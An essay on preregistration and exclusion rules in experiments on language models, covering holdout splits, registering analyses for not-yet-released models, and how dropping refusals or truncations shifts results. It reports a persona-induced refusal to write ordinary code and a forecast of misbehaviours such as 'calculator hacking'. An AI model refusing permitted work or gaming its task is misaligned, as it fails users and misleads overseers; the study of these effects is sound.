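In most experiments on a model's behaviour, the data don't exist until the model answers, so researchers can only hold back the questions. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied the prompts, token limits and parsers that surround a model. They split each set of questions into parts for searching, replication and final testing, and fixed their plan before giving a model any question from the last two parts. In their fourth study, they failed to commit one set of hashes before the first replication call, so they downgraded all of that study's results to descriptive. Researchers could still send held-back questions to the model at any time, unless they register the experiment for a model that nobody has released yet.

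### Registering what will follow from a result

A researcher can run a registered test exactly as planned and then argue that the result doesn't matter. To prevent this, the plan can also state what each outcome will lead to.

Bronder did so twice. The first series ran four versions of the game ten times each. Under the plan, a version was stable if at least eight of its ten runs ended the same way. If versions were unstable, the next series would have to use at least ten runs of each, and Bronder would label earlier comparisons based on single runs as single draws. Three of the four versions were unstable, so Bronder did both. The commitment covered only the next series, and the following one used five runs of each version.

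The later plan also had what Bronder calls a protected-null clause. Bronder expected the model to claim that it had finished the quest, or that it knew the quest was impossible, most often with a heroic narrator and least often with a work-log narrator. In the clause, Bronder stated in advance that finding no such order would be publishable and that nobody should keep reanalysing the data to find one. The model made such claims in 19 of 60 games with each of these two narrators, and Bronder reported the prediction as false. Bronder also noticed that the claims were more common with narrators that had any special voice than with a plain one, 55 in 180 games against 9 in 60, and presented this as an idea for a new experiment. Nothing enforces such a clause, and Bronder made the repository public only on submitting the paper, so outsiders could not have held Bronder to it if the null result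 had gone unpublished.

A registered target is less useful when the registration doesn't say what missing it would mean. Kurtulush registered that a judge model should agree with the study's labels for the type of reasoning in each benchmark, with a kappa of at least 0.7. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Kurtulush reported a kappa of 0.293, below the target, and argued that the hypotheses needed only a coarser grouping of the benchmarks. That may be right, but the argument would be more persuasive if the registration had said what a low kappa would mean for the hypotheses.

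Fixing everything in advance also means that researchers must sometimes report an analysis they no longer believe in. Bronder had registered kappa as the measure of agreement between two human coders. The coders agreed on 19 of 28 cases, yet kappa was −0.13, which is worse than chance. Kappa was close to meaningless here because the sample included only cases that a first reader had already flagged, and one coder said yes to 26 of them. Bronder reported it anyway and added better measures, labelled as chosen afterwards. This seems to be the right approach, because readers get the useful number and can see that nobody picked it for its value.

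### Cheap runs and prior exploration

The economists John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning argue that registration makes sense when experiments are expensive. When a run takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, they write in a passage that Vaccaro quotes, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make registration more necessary, because they make a hidden search easier. She draws a comparison with meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of published studies, which also costs almost nothing. Researchers now widely endorse registering meta-analyses in advance, because the results depend so much on which studies they include.

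Vaccaro says that registration supplies the friction that cost no longer does. She is right that low cost increases the need for friction, but it doesn't follow that registration meets that need, because filing a plan adds no friction to runs done before it. The objection from cost is therefore strongest when combined with the objection that researchers can explore first and then register whatever worked.

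Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, illustrate this with an example in which the Greek physician Hippocrates studies ten soldiers with brain injuries. He suspects that compassion comes from the heart and reason from the brain. After a first look at the soldiers, he registers only the idea about the brain. His registered study succeeds, and nobody hears about his idea about the heart.

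Exploring before registering does less harm with new human participants than with models. If a psychologist tries 15 wordings, none of which has any real effect, and registers the best, the registered study still has only a 5% chance of a false positive, because it tests new people. But someone might try 15 wordings on a model and register the best one for the same model and the same 40 questions. If the 15 tests are independent, the best one is significant 54% of the time (1 − 0.95^15). With 50 replies per question, the median answers will barely change when the experiment runs again, so the registered result will mostly repeat the pilot. The effect may be real for that wording and those 40 questions, but the registration would make it look like a successful test of something general.

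Vaccaro argues that researchers should disclose how many prompts they tried in pilots, on which models, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. This works well when researchers are honest. Xu and Chen, for example, disclose that a pilot had already shown which way two of their hypotheses were likely to come out, and that they twice changed the set of tests for one of those hypotheses after seeing the pilot's figures. Readers can discount those results accordingly. Vaccaro concedes that disclosure does nothing about researchers who lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. That is probably true when several people work on a project, because one of them might reveal the lie, but a person working alone can delete pilot runs without leaving a trace.

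Using different questions for the pilot is a better remedy than disclosure alone, because a wording that worked by accident on the pilot questions may well fail on the new ones. Moon tested the effect of one instruction on 80 separate questions before fixing the design, and kept the questions from an earlier pilot out of the main experiment. Xu and Chen set aside 700 items for their pilot. The method still relies on researchers being honest about which questions they tried, and it doesn't help if the effect is peculiar to one model.

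### Arbitrary configurations and open code

Another objection is that any single configuration is arbitrary. If Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment can give opposite results, registering one of them beforehand ensures an honest result, but only about a version that few people care about in particular. Vaccaro agrees and suggests registering the whole set, with a rule for combining the results. This is her most convincing reply, and it is practical because the versions are cheap to run, which is also what caused the problem.

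The rule for combining results needs as much care as the set of specifications. In the simulated survey of American voters, the expected gap between the parties appeared in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications on the three questions. All three results would count as robust under a simple majority rule, two under a 90% threshold, and none if every specification had to agree. A researcher who registered the set but not the rule could choose the rule after seeing the results. The researcher's choice of specifications is still somewhat arbitrary, but readers can see it and extend the set if they disagree.

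Some machine-learning researchers think that open code is enough, since anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces only the configuration the researchers settled on. This is true of code published at the end of a project, but the objection wouldn't apply to a complete history with every prompt and output, because readers could see the failed attempts. They could even learn more from such a history than from a registration, though they would have to trust that it was complete, just as they have to trust a list of pilots.

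### The debate in natural-language processing

In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed registration for natural-language processing (NLP), the field that develops and tests language software. They wanted reviewers to judge a study's plan before the results existed, so that negative findings would have the same chance of publication as positive ones. NLP researchers have argued about the idea since then, and Søgaard and colleagues set out the arguments as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The supporter adds that reviewers could catch design errors before anyone spends money on computing.

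Sceptics object that much good work in the field starts without a hypothesis. Researchers who explored how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, for example, could not have known in advance which patterns would be interesting. Supporters answer that exploratory work need not register, which seems sufficient as far as the rules go. But if registered papers gain prestige, supervisors may steer students towards safe predictions, and labelling other work as exploratory won't prevent that. Sceptics also expect the forms to grow longer every year, though short ones are possible. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes a lightweight template for machine learning and expresses cautious optimism about it.

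Reused data are a more serious problem because many NLP papers test new methods on old benchmarks, whose contents and typical scores are well known. If researchers had to register before the data existed, each dataset would support only one registered study. The supporter welcomes this as a reason to create new test sets. The problem is milder in experiments on models because each experiment collects new replies, even to old questions. But a researcher who has read many papers about a benchmark can often guess the result of the next experiment.

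Negative results are harder to establish because one success is enough to show that a technique can help, while showing that it doesn't help would require trying every way of using it. Registration does not change this. The supporter concedes the point and claims only that reviewing plans first would stop reviewers from treating negative results more harshly. Narrowing the hypothesis to the average effect over a registered set of configurations would go further, because the same experiment could then count for or against it.

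Registration could also let researchers claim an idea before doing the work, and so discourage others from pursuing it. Keeping the plans private would solve that, but then two groups might unknowingly do the same study. The sceptic also suspects that people who have publicly predicted a result will try harder to find it, though Søgaard and colleagues offer no evidence for this. Bronder and Fukushima both reported failed predictions, but neither had made the prediction public beforehand, so their honesty is little help in judging whether the suspicion is right.

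As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for confirmatory work where a false positive could do serious harm, as in medical or legal decision systems. Elsewhere, they argue, mistakes do little damage because other researchers quickly find and correct them through replication. Replication offers less protection than they suggest. Xu and Chen examined an earlier search for better prompts and settings. Its gain had held up on a second batch of questions, but they found that the program had been sending the model the correct answers all along. Registration would not have caught that fault either. It would help with results that come from selective searching, some of which are harmful outside medicine and law. If an experiment finds that a model reports its own internal states accurately, people may rely on those reports long before anyone tries other wordings of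 the prompt.

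## Running the registered analysis on the next model released

Registration alone can't stop researchers from exploring on a released model first and then registering whatever worked. In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah proposed running the registered analysis on a model that did not exist when the analysis was registered.

### The protocol

The protocol has four steps:

1. Researchers settle the whole procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as they like.
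2. They register the procedure, the analysis plan and a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait.
4. They run the plan on the first eligible model to come out, and that run is the confirmatory analysis. Anything they run on later models is follow-up.

The eligibility rule keeps researchers from choosing which model to test. In their trial of the protocol, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah accepted general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They excluded small versions and specialized models, such as those for coding. If several models came out together, they would take the one listed earliest, and they would skip any model that gave mostly invalid answers.

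Running the registered analysis on the next model released should protect against flexible analysis in two ways. Researchers can't try out configurations on a model that isn't available yet, and a configuration that happens to give a false result on one model may not do so on the next. The first protection is guaranteed if the model really is unavailable, but whether the second holds is an empirical question.

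"Unavailable" needs a careful definition. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20. They date its release to 31 March, as does OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20* page. But according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), the developer log xAI keeps under its newer name, Grok 4.20 went live on 10 March. Other people could therefore have queried the model for 15 days before the registration, when it was supposed to be unreleased. Nothing suggests that Thomas, Gligorić and Shah did, but readers have to trust that they didn't, and the protocol is supposed to make that trust unnecessary. A safer rule would count a model as released once any outsider can use it through any channel. Even under that rule, a company's own staff and early testers could query a model before it counted as released.

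A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next eligible model. The wait would be longer under a narrower rule, such as one that allows only one company's models.

Waiting for a new model would protect less against false results if the analysis were not registered. Four of the six eligible models released after the registration still gave a false result in at least one of the 11 configurations that Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tried, so a researcher free to try different configurations on the new model could usually have found one.

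### The test on two tasks

To measure how often false results carry over, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah used two tasks with known answers. In the first, they asked models whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews for a machine-learning conference. The reviews were written in 2020, before the public had chatbots, so the true share of AI-written reviews is 0%. In the second, they gave models 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days for one user of a calorie-tracking app, and asked which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower in 50% of the pairs.

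Each task had 11 configurations. Some changed only the sampling settings, and three gave the model ten items at a time instead of one. Others pushed the model towards an answer, for example by telling it that the second day was a follow-up and that the person might have switched to healthier food by then.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah called a result a hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They ran 14 models from before the registration and six from after it, in order of release. For every hack, they asked what would have happened if a researcher had registered that configuration at the time and run it on the next model. Write H(m, c) = 1 if configuration *c* is a hack on model *m*, and 0 if it is not. Then

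mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and there is a next model}

where # means "the number of" and the next model is the next one that gave usable answers in that configuration.

| | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Mitigation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

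The registered part of the test was the step from GPT-5.4, the last model before the registration, to Grok 4.20. Seven configurations were hacks on GPT-5.4, one with the reviews and six with the diaries. Six of the seven failed on Grok 4.20.

### How many hacks would have failed anyway

A hack can fail on the next model because the new model lacks the old one's quirk, or because the first result was luck. The diary task is badly exposed to luck. Suppose a model has no idea which day was lower and guesses. The probability that it picks the second day at least 53 times in 100 is

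P(X ≥ 53) = Σ C(100, k) / 2^100, summed over k from 53 to 100, or about 0.31

So about 31% of guessing runs count as hacks. A repeat of one of them has a 69% chance of falling below 53%, whether on a new model or the same one. The protocol's 72.7% is hardly any better.

Real models do more than guess, so 31% is only a rough guide, but the published results provide a more direct check. The diary task has 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, and 44 of them (24%) reached 53%. After a hack, the next model reached 53% in 12 of 44 cases (27%). Knowing that a configuration had reached 53% on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would do so on the next, as one would expect if most of the hacks were luck. The registered step is no more informative, because although five of the six diary hacks failed on Grok 4.20, at least five would fail about 40% of the time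 with independent guesses.

Some of the carry-over looks like more than luck, because ten of the 12 diary hacks that carried over came from two configurations, one that showed the model worked examples and one that made its sampling less random. Perhaps the examples nudge many models towards the second day. This pattern emerged only after the results were in, so it is a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

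Thomas, Gligorić and Shah repeated the analysis with other thresholds and found that the mitigation rate stayed high unless the threshold was very low. This supports their choice of 53%, but it doesn't rule out luck, because lucky runs also recur less often as the threshold rises. With a threshold of 55%, their results give 19 diary hacks, of which 16 (84%) fail on the next model, compared with the 82% that pure guessing would give.

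With 100 answers, the 53% threshold corresponds to a one-sided test at a significance level of 31%, rather than the usual 5%. A test at 5% would require 59 answers out of 100. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro in configurations where some of its answers were unusable. Nearly all of the diary "hacks" are therefore results that a researcher could not have published as significant.

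The review task is better evidence because its true value is zero, so a model that makes no mistakes never produces a hack, and a hack requires at least three errors. Of 197 usable combinations, 23 (12%) were hacks. When a configuration produced a hack on one model, it produced one on the next model 26% of the time. The hacks therefore reflect something lasting about the configurations, although about three-quarters of them did not recur on the next model.

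Even so, 10 of the 23 were exactly at the threshold, where one changed label would remove the hack. The one review hack in the registered step went from four reviews on GPT-5.4 to two on Grok 4.20. Some hacks grew instead. With ten reviews at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 3% as AI-written and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13%. A researcher who had registered that configuration would have got a false result about four times as large, and the registration would have made it look more credible.

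The natural control is to rerun each hack on the old model with new items. If most hacks failed there too, the change of model would explain few of the failures. Registering the analysis before the new model's release would still have prevented researchers from searching for hacks on it. That is the protocol's main advantage, and it doesn't depend on any mitigation rate.

### Determined researchers and true effects

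A researcher who wants a false result will carefully choose which hack to register rather than pick one at random, so Thomas, Gligorić and Shah also tried two strategies for choosing. They registered either the configuration with the highest value on the latest model or the one that had been a hack most often so far. The mitigation rate was still at least 60%, and at least 50% when they considered one company's models at a time. Luck also affects these rates, and some of the single-company groups contained very few hacks.

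The next-model rule does not stop researchers from privately registering several plans and citing the one that succeeded. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah rely on the registries to address this, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF eventually makes plans public.

They also tested whether real effects carry over to the next model, since a safeguard that blocked true findings along with false ones would be useless. They resampled the diary pairs so that the second day really was lower in 55% of them, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. When one model detected the effect, they checked whether the next model did too, and compared the results with those from running the same model again on resampled pairs. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size, so they concluded that changing models causes no detectable loss of statistical power.

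Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality. The power also looks higher than it should because the test used the same lenient 53% threshold. If each answer has a 55% chance of being "second day", 100 answers will reach 53 about 70% of the time but 59 only about a quarter of the time. Researchers who apply the protocol with a conventional test will need far more items to detect small effects.

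### When the model is the subject

Both tasks used models as measuring instruments. Humans wrote the 2020 reviews, so if two models disagree about who wrote one, one of the models is wrong. But in research on AI cognition, the model is the subject, so if GPT-5.4 shows an effect and Grok 4.20 does not, both results may be correct.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, lists flexible analysis and failure to generalise as separate threats. An effect fails to generalise when it is real in one model but absent from others. If the registered analysis does not find the effect in the next model, either threat could be the reason.

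A real effect can change greatly between models. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to choose between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Half the questions were neutral and half invited agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The "right?" raised agreement in older models and lowered it in newer ones. The effect went from +4 to −28 percentage points across the GPT models, from +7 to −32 across Claude, and from +16 to −11 across Qwen. A researcher who had found the effect in an early model and registered the same prediction for a much later one would have seen it reverse, even without any p-hacking.

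A registered prediction about how the effect changes from model to model can succeed on a new model where a prediction of the old effect would fail. Two models released during Parikh's study, for example, fitted its downward trend. But the trend may depend on the wording of the question. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which covers 106 models, a tag raised GPT-4o mini's agreement by 14 points in questions that named both options and lowered it by 11 points in another type of question.

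Studies of introspection have the same problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found the most introspective awareness in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested. If the next eligible model were weaker, the effect might well be missing, and this would not count against the finding about Opus. Even the direction of an effect can differ between models. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection helped Qwen-32B detect concepts that researchers had injected into its activations, but cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

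The remedy is probably to register two runs, one on the next model and one on the original model with new questions. If the effect appears in neither, the original finding was probably an accident of the wording or the questions. If it appears only in the original model, the two models differ. The second run requires the original model to be available unchanged, which is certain only for models with downloadable weights. Experiments that inject concepts usually need such models anyway.

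Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real conversations with earlier models, had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply, and counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They used these counts to predict how common each kind would be in GPT-5.4's conversations with users. Because they changed the method after the model's release, they had to avoid seeing the outcomes while they worked, and they froze the predictions before looking.

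They had registered the hypothesis that these forecasts would beat assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The worst forecast was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. To find out why the forecasts missed, they had GPT-5.4 reply again to openings from its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they probably came from the simulation rather than from a change in what users were asking.

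Forecasts like these are about the new model itself, so nobody can explain away a failure by saying that the new model is different. Researchers can register a claim about models in general in a similar way if it says how the effect should vary. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) registered predictions of benchmark scores based on models' measured abilities. The predictions were reasonably accurate for models that came out later, although somewhat off for simple prompting. For anchoring, a researcher could register the prediction that more capable models will be less anchored and test it on the next ten releases. A single model that showed no anchoring would then be one data point and not a refutation.

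## Rules for leaving out responses, items, models and measures

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah registered a rule that let them skip any new model that gave mostly invalid answers. Researchers also leave out single responses, whole items (questions or tasks) and outcome measures. They often have good reasons. For example, a reply that a server cut off after two words is no evidence about anchoring. Fixing the rule in advance stops researchers from dropping whatever contradicts their hypothesis, but the rule can still bias a comparison if it removes more responses from one condition than from the other.

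### Responses

Whether researchers drop refusals, retry them or count them as a kind of answer can reverse a conclusion. Suppose researchers test whether a priest persona makes a model more likely to approve of a lie. They take 200 yes-or-no dilemmas and randomly assign 100 to each condition.

| | No persona | Priest |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 54 | 36 |
| Disapproves | 36 | 9 |
| Refuses to answer | 10 | 55 |

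An ordinary two-sided test of the difference between two proportions then gives these results:

| Rule for refusals | No persona | Priest | p | Apparent effect of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 54 of 90 approve (60%) | 36 of 45 approve (80%) | 0.02 | More approval |
| Retry until the model answers | 60 of 100 approve | 80 of 100 approve | 0.002 | More approval, with stronger evidence |
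| Count them as "no" | 54 of 100 approve | 36 of 100 approve | 0.01 | Less approval |
| Treat them as a category | 10 of 100 refuse | 55 of 100 refuse | < 0.001 | Many more refusals |

The second row assumes that the model eventually answers every dilemma it refused and approves as often as it did in the others. Counting refusals as "no" is reasonable for estimating how often users would see the model approve of a lie, but misleading for estimating what the model would say if it had to choose. Dropping the refusals doesn't solve this, because the model may have refused mostly the dilemmas in which, as the priest, it would have disapproved. Depending on the missing answers, the effect on approval could be anywhere from −28 points (all 10 refusals without a persona become "yes" and all 55 of the priest's become "no") to +37 points (the reverse), so the only firm conclusion is that the persona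 makes the model refuse more.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, also had to decide how to treat trials without an answer. They gave ten models a search tool and swapped the order of two documents on the results page, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials. Xiao and Yu counted these trials as not adopting the wrong answer, so putting the wrong document first raised adoption by only 7.6 points, the smallest effect of the ten. But their counts imply that when GLM-5 did choose, it adopted the wrong answer at least 15 times out of 17 with the wrong document first, and at most twice out of 27 with the right one first. Dropping the undecided trials would give an effect of about 90 points. Both figures are correct, because document order almost completely determines the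 answers GLM-5 gives, but GLM-5 seldom gives one.

Claude Fable 5, another of Xiao and Yu's models, returned nothing in 40 of 200 trials in one condition and 34 of 200 in the other. In the pairs with both responses, the wrong document raised adoption by 9.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 16.7. The interval excludes zero, but depending on the missing responses, the true figure for all 200 pairs could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points. They did not count this result as a detected effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only three missing responses, and its range was 20.0 to 21.5 points.

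Dropping refusals is especially misleading when the treatment is supposed to change how often a model answers. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested a model before and after safety training on 8,139 questions about social groups. None of the questions gave enough information for an answer, so the right response was "unknown". Stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, but as a share of the questions the model answered, they rose from 86% to 93%. The share rose because answers that went against the stereotype fell even more steeply, from 223 to 40. The model had not become more prejudiced, since it had already given 517 of the 535 stereotyped answers before the training.

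Assumptions about unreadable answers can also be wrong. Han considered counting 148 of them as going against the stereotype, but then read the raw text and found that 42 contained a choice, and 34 of those choices were stereotyped.

An exclusion rule set in advance can still bias the results. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) described two communities to nine models. Both had the same ratio of good to bad behaviour, but one had twice as many descriptions. The models had to pick a teammate from one of the communities, and a preference for the one with more descriptions counted as perceiving a false pattern. Mai and colleagues dropped outputs that made no choice, under a rule set beforehand and applied to every model. But an output that makes no choice because the communities are equally good shows no false pattern,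 so the rule removes some of the best evidence against the hypothesis.

### Trials that the model answered correctly

Researchers who study how a model reasons sometimes keep only the trials it answered correctly, because they take the others to show confusion. This distorts the results when the condition being tested also affects correctness. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 50 easy questions and 60% on each of 50 hard ones, and gets them all right. Its average confidence is 75%. The researchers then add a distracting paragraph, which makes the model miss 40 of the hard questions but doesn't change its confidence on any of them. The 60 correct answers now include 50 to easy questions and 10 to hard ones, so their average confidence is 85%. The distraction appears to have raised the model's confidence by ten points, but the average rose only because the researchers excluded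 the 40 hard questions it missed.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the error within one condition. Let *A* be the behaviour of interest and *C* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

average of *A* on correct trials − average of *A* on all trials = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *C*), measures how much the behaviour and correctness vary together. Pan and Pan gave the model GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, then changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. It did in 507 cases. The model had solved 515 of the original problems, and 299 cases met both conditions. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives a gap of 0.074. Keeping only the problems that the model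 had originally solved therefore raises the score from 50.7% to 58.1%. This filter also raised the scores of the other three models with less than perfect accuracy, though two of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. At perfect accuracy the gap is always zero, because the filter removes nothing.

In a comparison of two conditions, the error is the difference between their gaps. The gaps could cancel out, but there is little reason to expect them to when one condition makes the model less accurate. Keeping every trial is safer if the behaviour can also be measured on wrong answers. Otherwise, researchers can use an earlier run without the manipulation to select the questions, so that both conditions contain the same ones.

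### Items

Researchers have good reason to drop a question that is ambiguous, has a mistake in its answer key or refers to a picture the model never received. But they tend to look for such faults in the questions whose results went against their hypothesis. Suppose there is no real anchoring effect, and scores on 40 anchoring questions vary randomly around zero in a bell curve. If a researcher finds faults in the five lowest-scoring questions and drops them, a one-sided test at the 5% level will give a significant result nearly half the time.

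*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) handled a late discovery better. After a review of the outcomes, the researchers found that 108 of the 1,273 examination questions might be missing an image. They kept all the questions in the main analysis and removed the 108 for every model only in an additional analysis.

Dropping an item from every condition also keeps a comparison balanced when only one condition is missing responses. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), content filters blocked 26 of 1,400 responses, all to Norwegian prompts. The researchers removed each affected question from all four language conditions for that model, which meant losing 52 responses. The comparison is fair, but it no longer covers the questions that set off the filters, which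 may be the ones where language matters most.

A model may refuse an item in one configuration but not in another. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) left two veterinary dilemmas out of its main set because some models refused them. With a fixed budget for reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused none of 480 trials with these dilemmas. In two other configurations it refused at least 471. Researchers who drop items because of refusals therefore need to say which configuration they used to decide.

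Rules for excluding incomplete questionnaires can discard a lot of data because of a few refusals. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model refused 37 of 1,500 personality questions, or about 2.5%. The researchers kept a questionnaire only if it had at least 14 valid answers out of 16 for every trait, which excluded five of the model's 15 questionnaires.

### Models

Researchers may drop a model because its provider has withdrawn it, it can't run under the experiment's settings, or it fails a basic competence check. Deciding late to drop a model is especially risky because an experiment may include only a few models, and each can change the overall conclusion.

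In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested whether models admit ignorance, using 3,000 questions that the models were unlikely to be able to answer, such as questions about invented people. They registered 21 routes, a route being one model reached through one provider. Six failed the eligibility checks, which covered the identity and reliability of the service and required the model to answer without hidden reasoning. They did not replace these routes with other models. The other 15 completed the test, and 14 of them entered the confirmatory analysis.

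The fifteenth was Gemini 2.5 Pro. About a third of its answers broke off mid-sentence, and it could rank anywhere from sixth to fifteenth depending on how those answers were scored. Şenol and colleagues had fixed the rule for detecting cut-off answers before they looked at any scores, and they applied it to every route. But the range of possible ranks can only be calculated from the scores, so the decision to leave the model out was not blind to them. They published the model's scores separately.

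Şenol and colleagues had registered eight pairs of older and newer models from the same families, but only four pairs remained after the exclusions. The newer model scored higher in all four, yet the p-value was 0.125, the lowest that their two-sided test can give with four pairs (2/2⁴). If the newer model had scored higher in all eight pairs, the p-value would have been 0.008. The exclusions were also not random, since two newer Gemini models were dropped because their reasoning could not be switched off. The result may therefore not apply to models that always reason before they answer.

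Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping a troublesome model in the analysis and checking whether the result depends on it. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgements, had unreadable answers from Claude Opus 4.6 in 22.3% of trials. The overall effect stayed at −0.17 standard deviations when Opus 4.6 was removed, so the study kept the model in.

### Measures, and a study of personas

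Researchers can drop an outcome measure that did not record what it was meant to, or that could not have shown the predicted effect. A study of personas shows that decisions about which responses to leave out and which measures to leave out can affect each other.

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona changes the code a model writes. The system message contained either no persona or a short biography of one of three people. Maya is an engineer who likes structure, Ron is an engineer who keeps things short, and Linnea is a research librarian. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each did 12 programming tasks five times under each of the four conditions, for a total of 480 completions. One registered hypothesis was that the personas would affect the two models differently (an interaction).

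Six completions, all from GPT-5.5 on a single task, reached the limit of 4,096 tokens and came back empty. Four used the Maya persona, one used Ron, one used Linnea, and none came from the condition without a persona. The interaction for output length in tokens had a p-value of 0.008 with all 480 completions and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ without the six. Both values are below the registered threshold of 0.0083, but leaving out the empty completions changed the evidence from borderline to very strong.

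Excluding even a few truncated completions can change the result. Without them, GPT-5.5 averaged 946 tokens as Maya and 1,208 with no persona, a drop of 22%. If Maya's four truncated completions are counted as 4,096 tokens each, her average rises to about 1,156 and the drop shrinks to 4%. The persona may have caused the truncations, since they occurred in four of Maya's five runs on that task and in none of the five without a persona. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the truncations were not random and report the results with and without the truncated completions.

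Salomon and colleagues treated refusals differently, scoring them as zero. With the Linnea persona, Opus wrote no code in 12 of 60 responses, one of which included the sentence "I think you've got the wrong Linnea". Average correctness fell from 0.92 without a persona to 0.67 with this one. If they had dropped the responses without code, it would have fallen only to about 0.84, and most of the study's most striking finding would have disappeared. Scoring a refusal as a failure seems right here, because the persona caused the refusals. But an empty response also leaves the user without code, so there is a case for scoring the truncated completions as failures too.

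The truncations also affected the hypothesis that the two engineers would make a model's code more consistent from run to run. Opus's results supported this, but only as Ron. Salomon and colleagues declared the hypothesis not evaluable on GPT-5.5 because the original scoring had treated the empty completions as code. They say that rescoring requires testing software that they left out of their public release but offer on request, so it may still be possible to test the hypothesis with the existing data.

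Salomon and colleagues dropped correctness as a main outcome because both models had done so well in pilots that an improvement could hardly show. In the main run, the models scored 0.92 and 0.97 without a persona. The researchers made the change in an amendment signed before that run, so its results can't have influenced the decision. They still reported correctness, so readers can see that it fell to 0.67.

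They changed the measure of length from tokens to visible characters only afterwards. They had a good reason, because the two companies count tokens differently and include text the user never sees in their counts. But the new measure also gave a far smaller p-value for the interaction, about 4.5 × 10⁻²².

Further checks weakened the findings. The registered analysis assumed that a persona has the same effect on every task, which makes the evidence look stronger if the effect varies. Salomon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, allowing for similarities between results on the same task. The interaction for correctness was no longer significant (p = 0.116). The interaction for tokens narrowly passed the registered threshold (p = 0.0074), even without the truncated completions. They had also found that the prompt for one task revealed what the hidden tests would check. Without that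 task, the p-value for tokens was 0.0185, above the threshold. The interaction for visible characters passed every check, but they had promoted that measure after the fact.

### What a sound rule contains

A sound exclusion rule depends on something that neither the outcome nor the condition can affect. The protocol for *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this. Researchers may drop a whole record only if it is a duplicate or if a technical fault unrelated to the condition stopped the request before its content could matter. They may replace such a failed request once, and they keep a record of both attempts. Timeouts, malformed answers and truncated answers stay in as outcomes. Under this rule, GPT-5.5's six empty completions would have remained in the analysis.

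The rule should also be the same for every model and condition. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) dropped 25 episodes in which GLM-5.3 reached its call limit but kept six unfinished episodes from two DeepSeek models, because the researchers had set the two rules at different times. They then applied each rule to all the models. The three main comparisons came out the same under either rule, but two smaller results for GLM-5.3 changed from an increase to no clear change when the 25 episodes were included.

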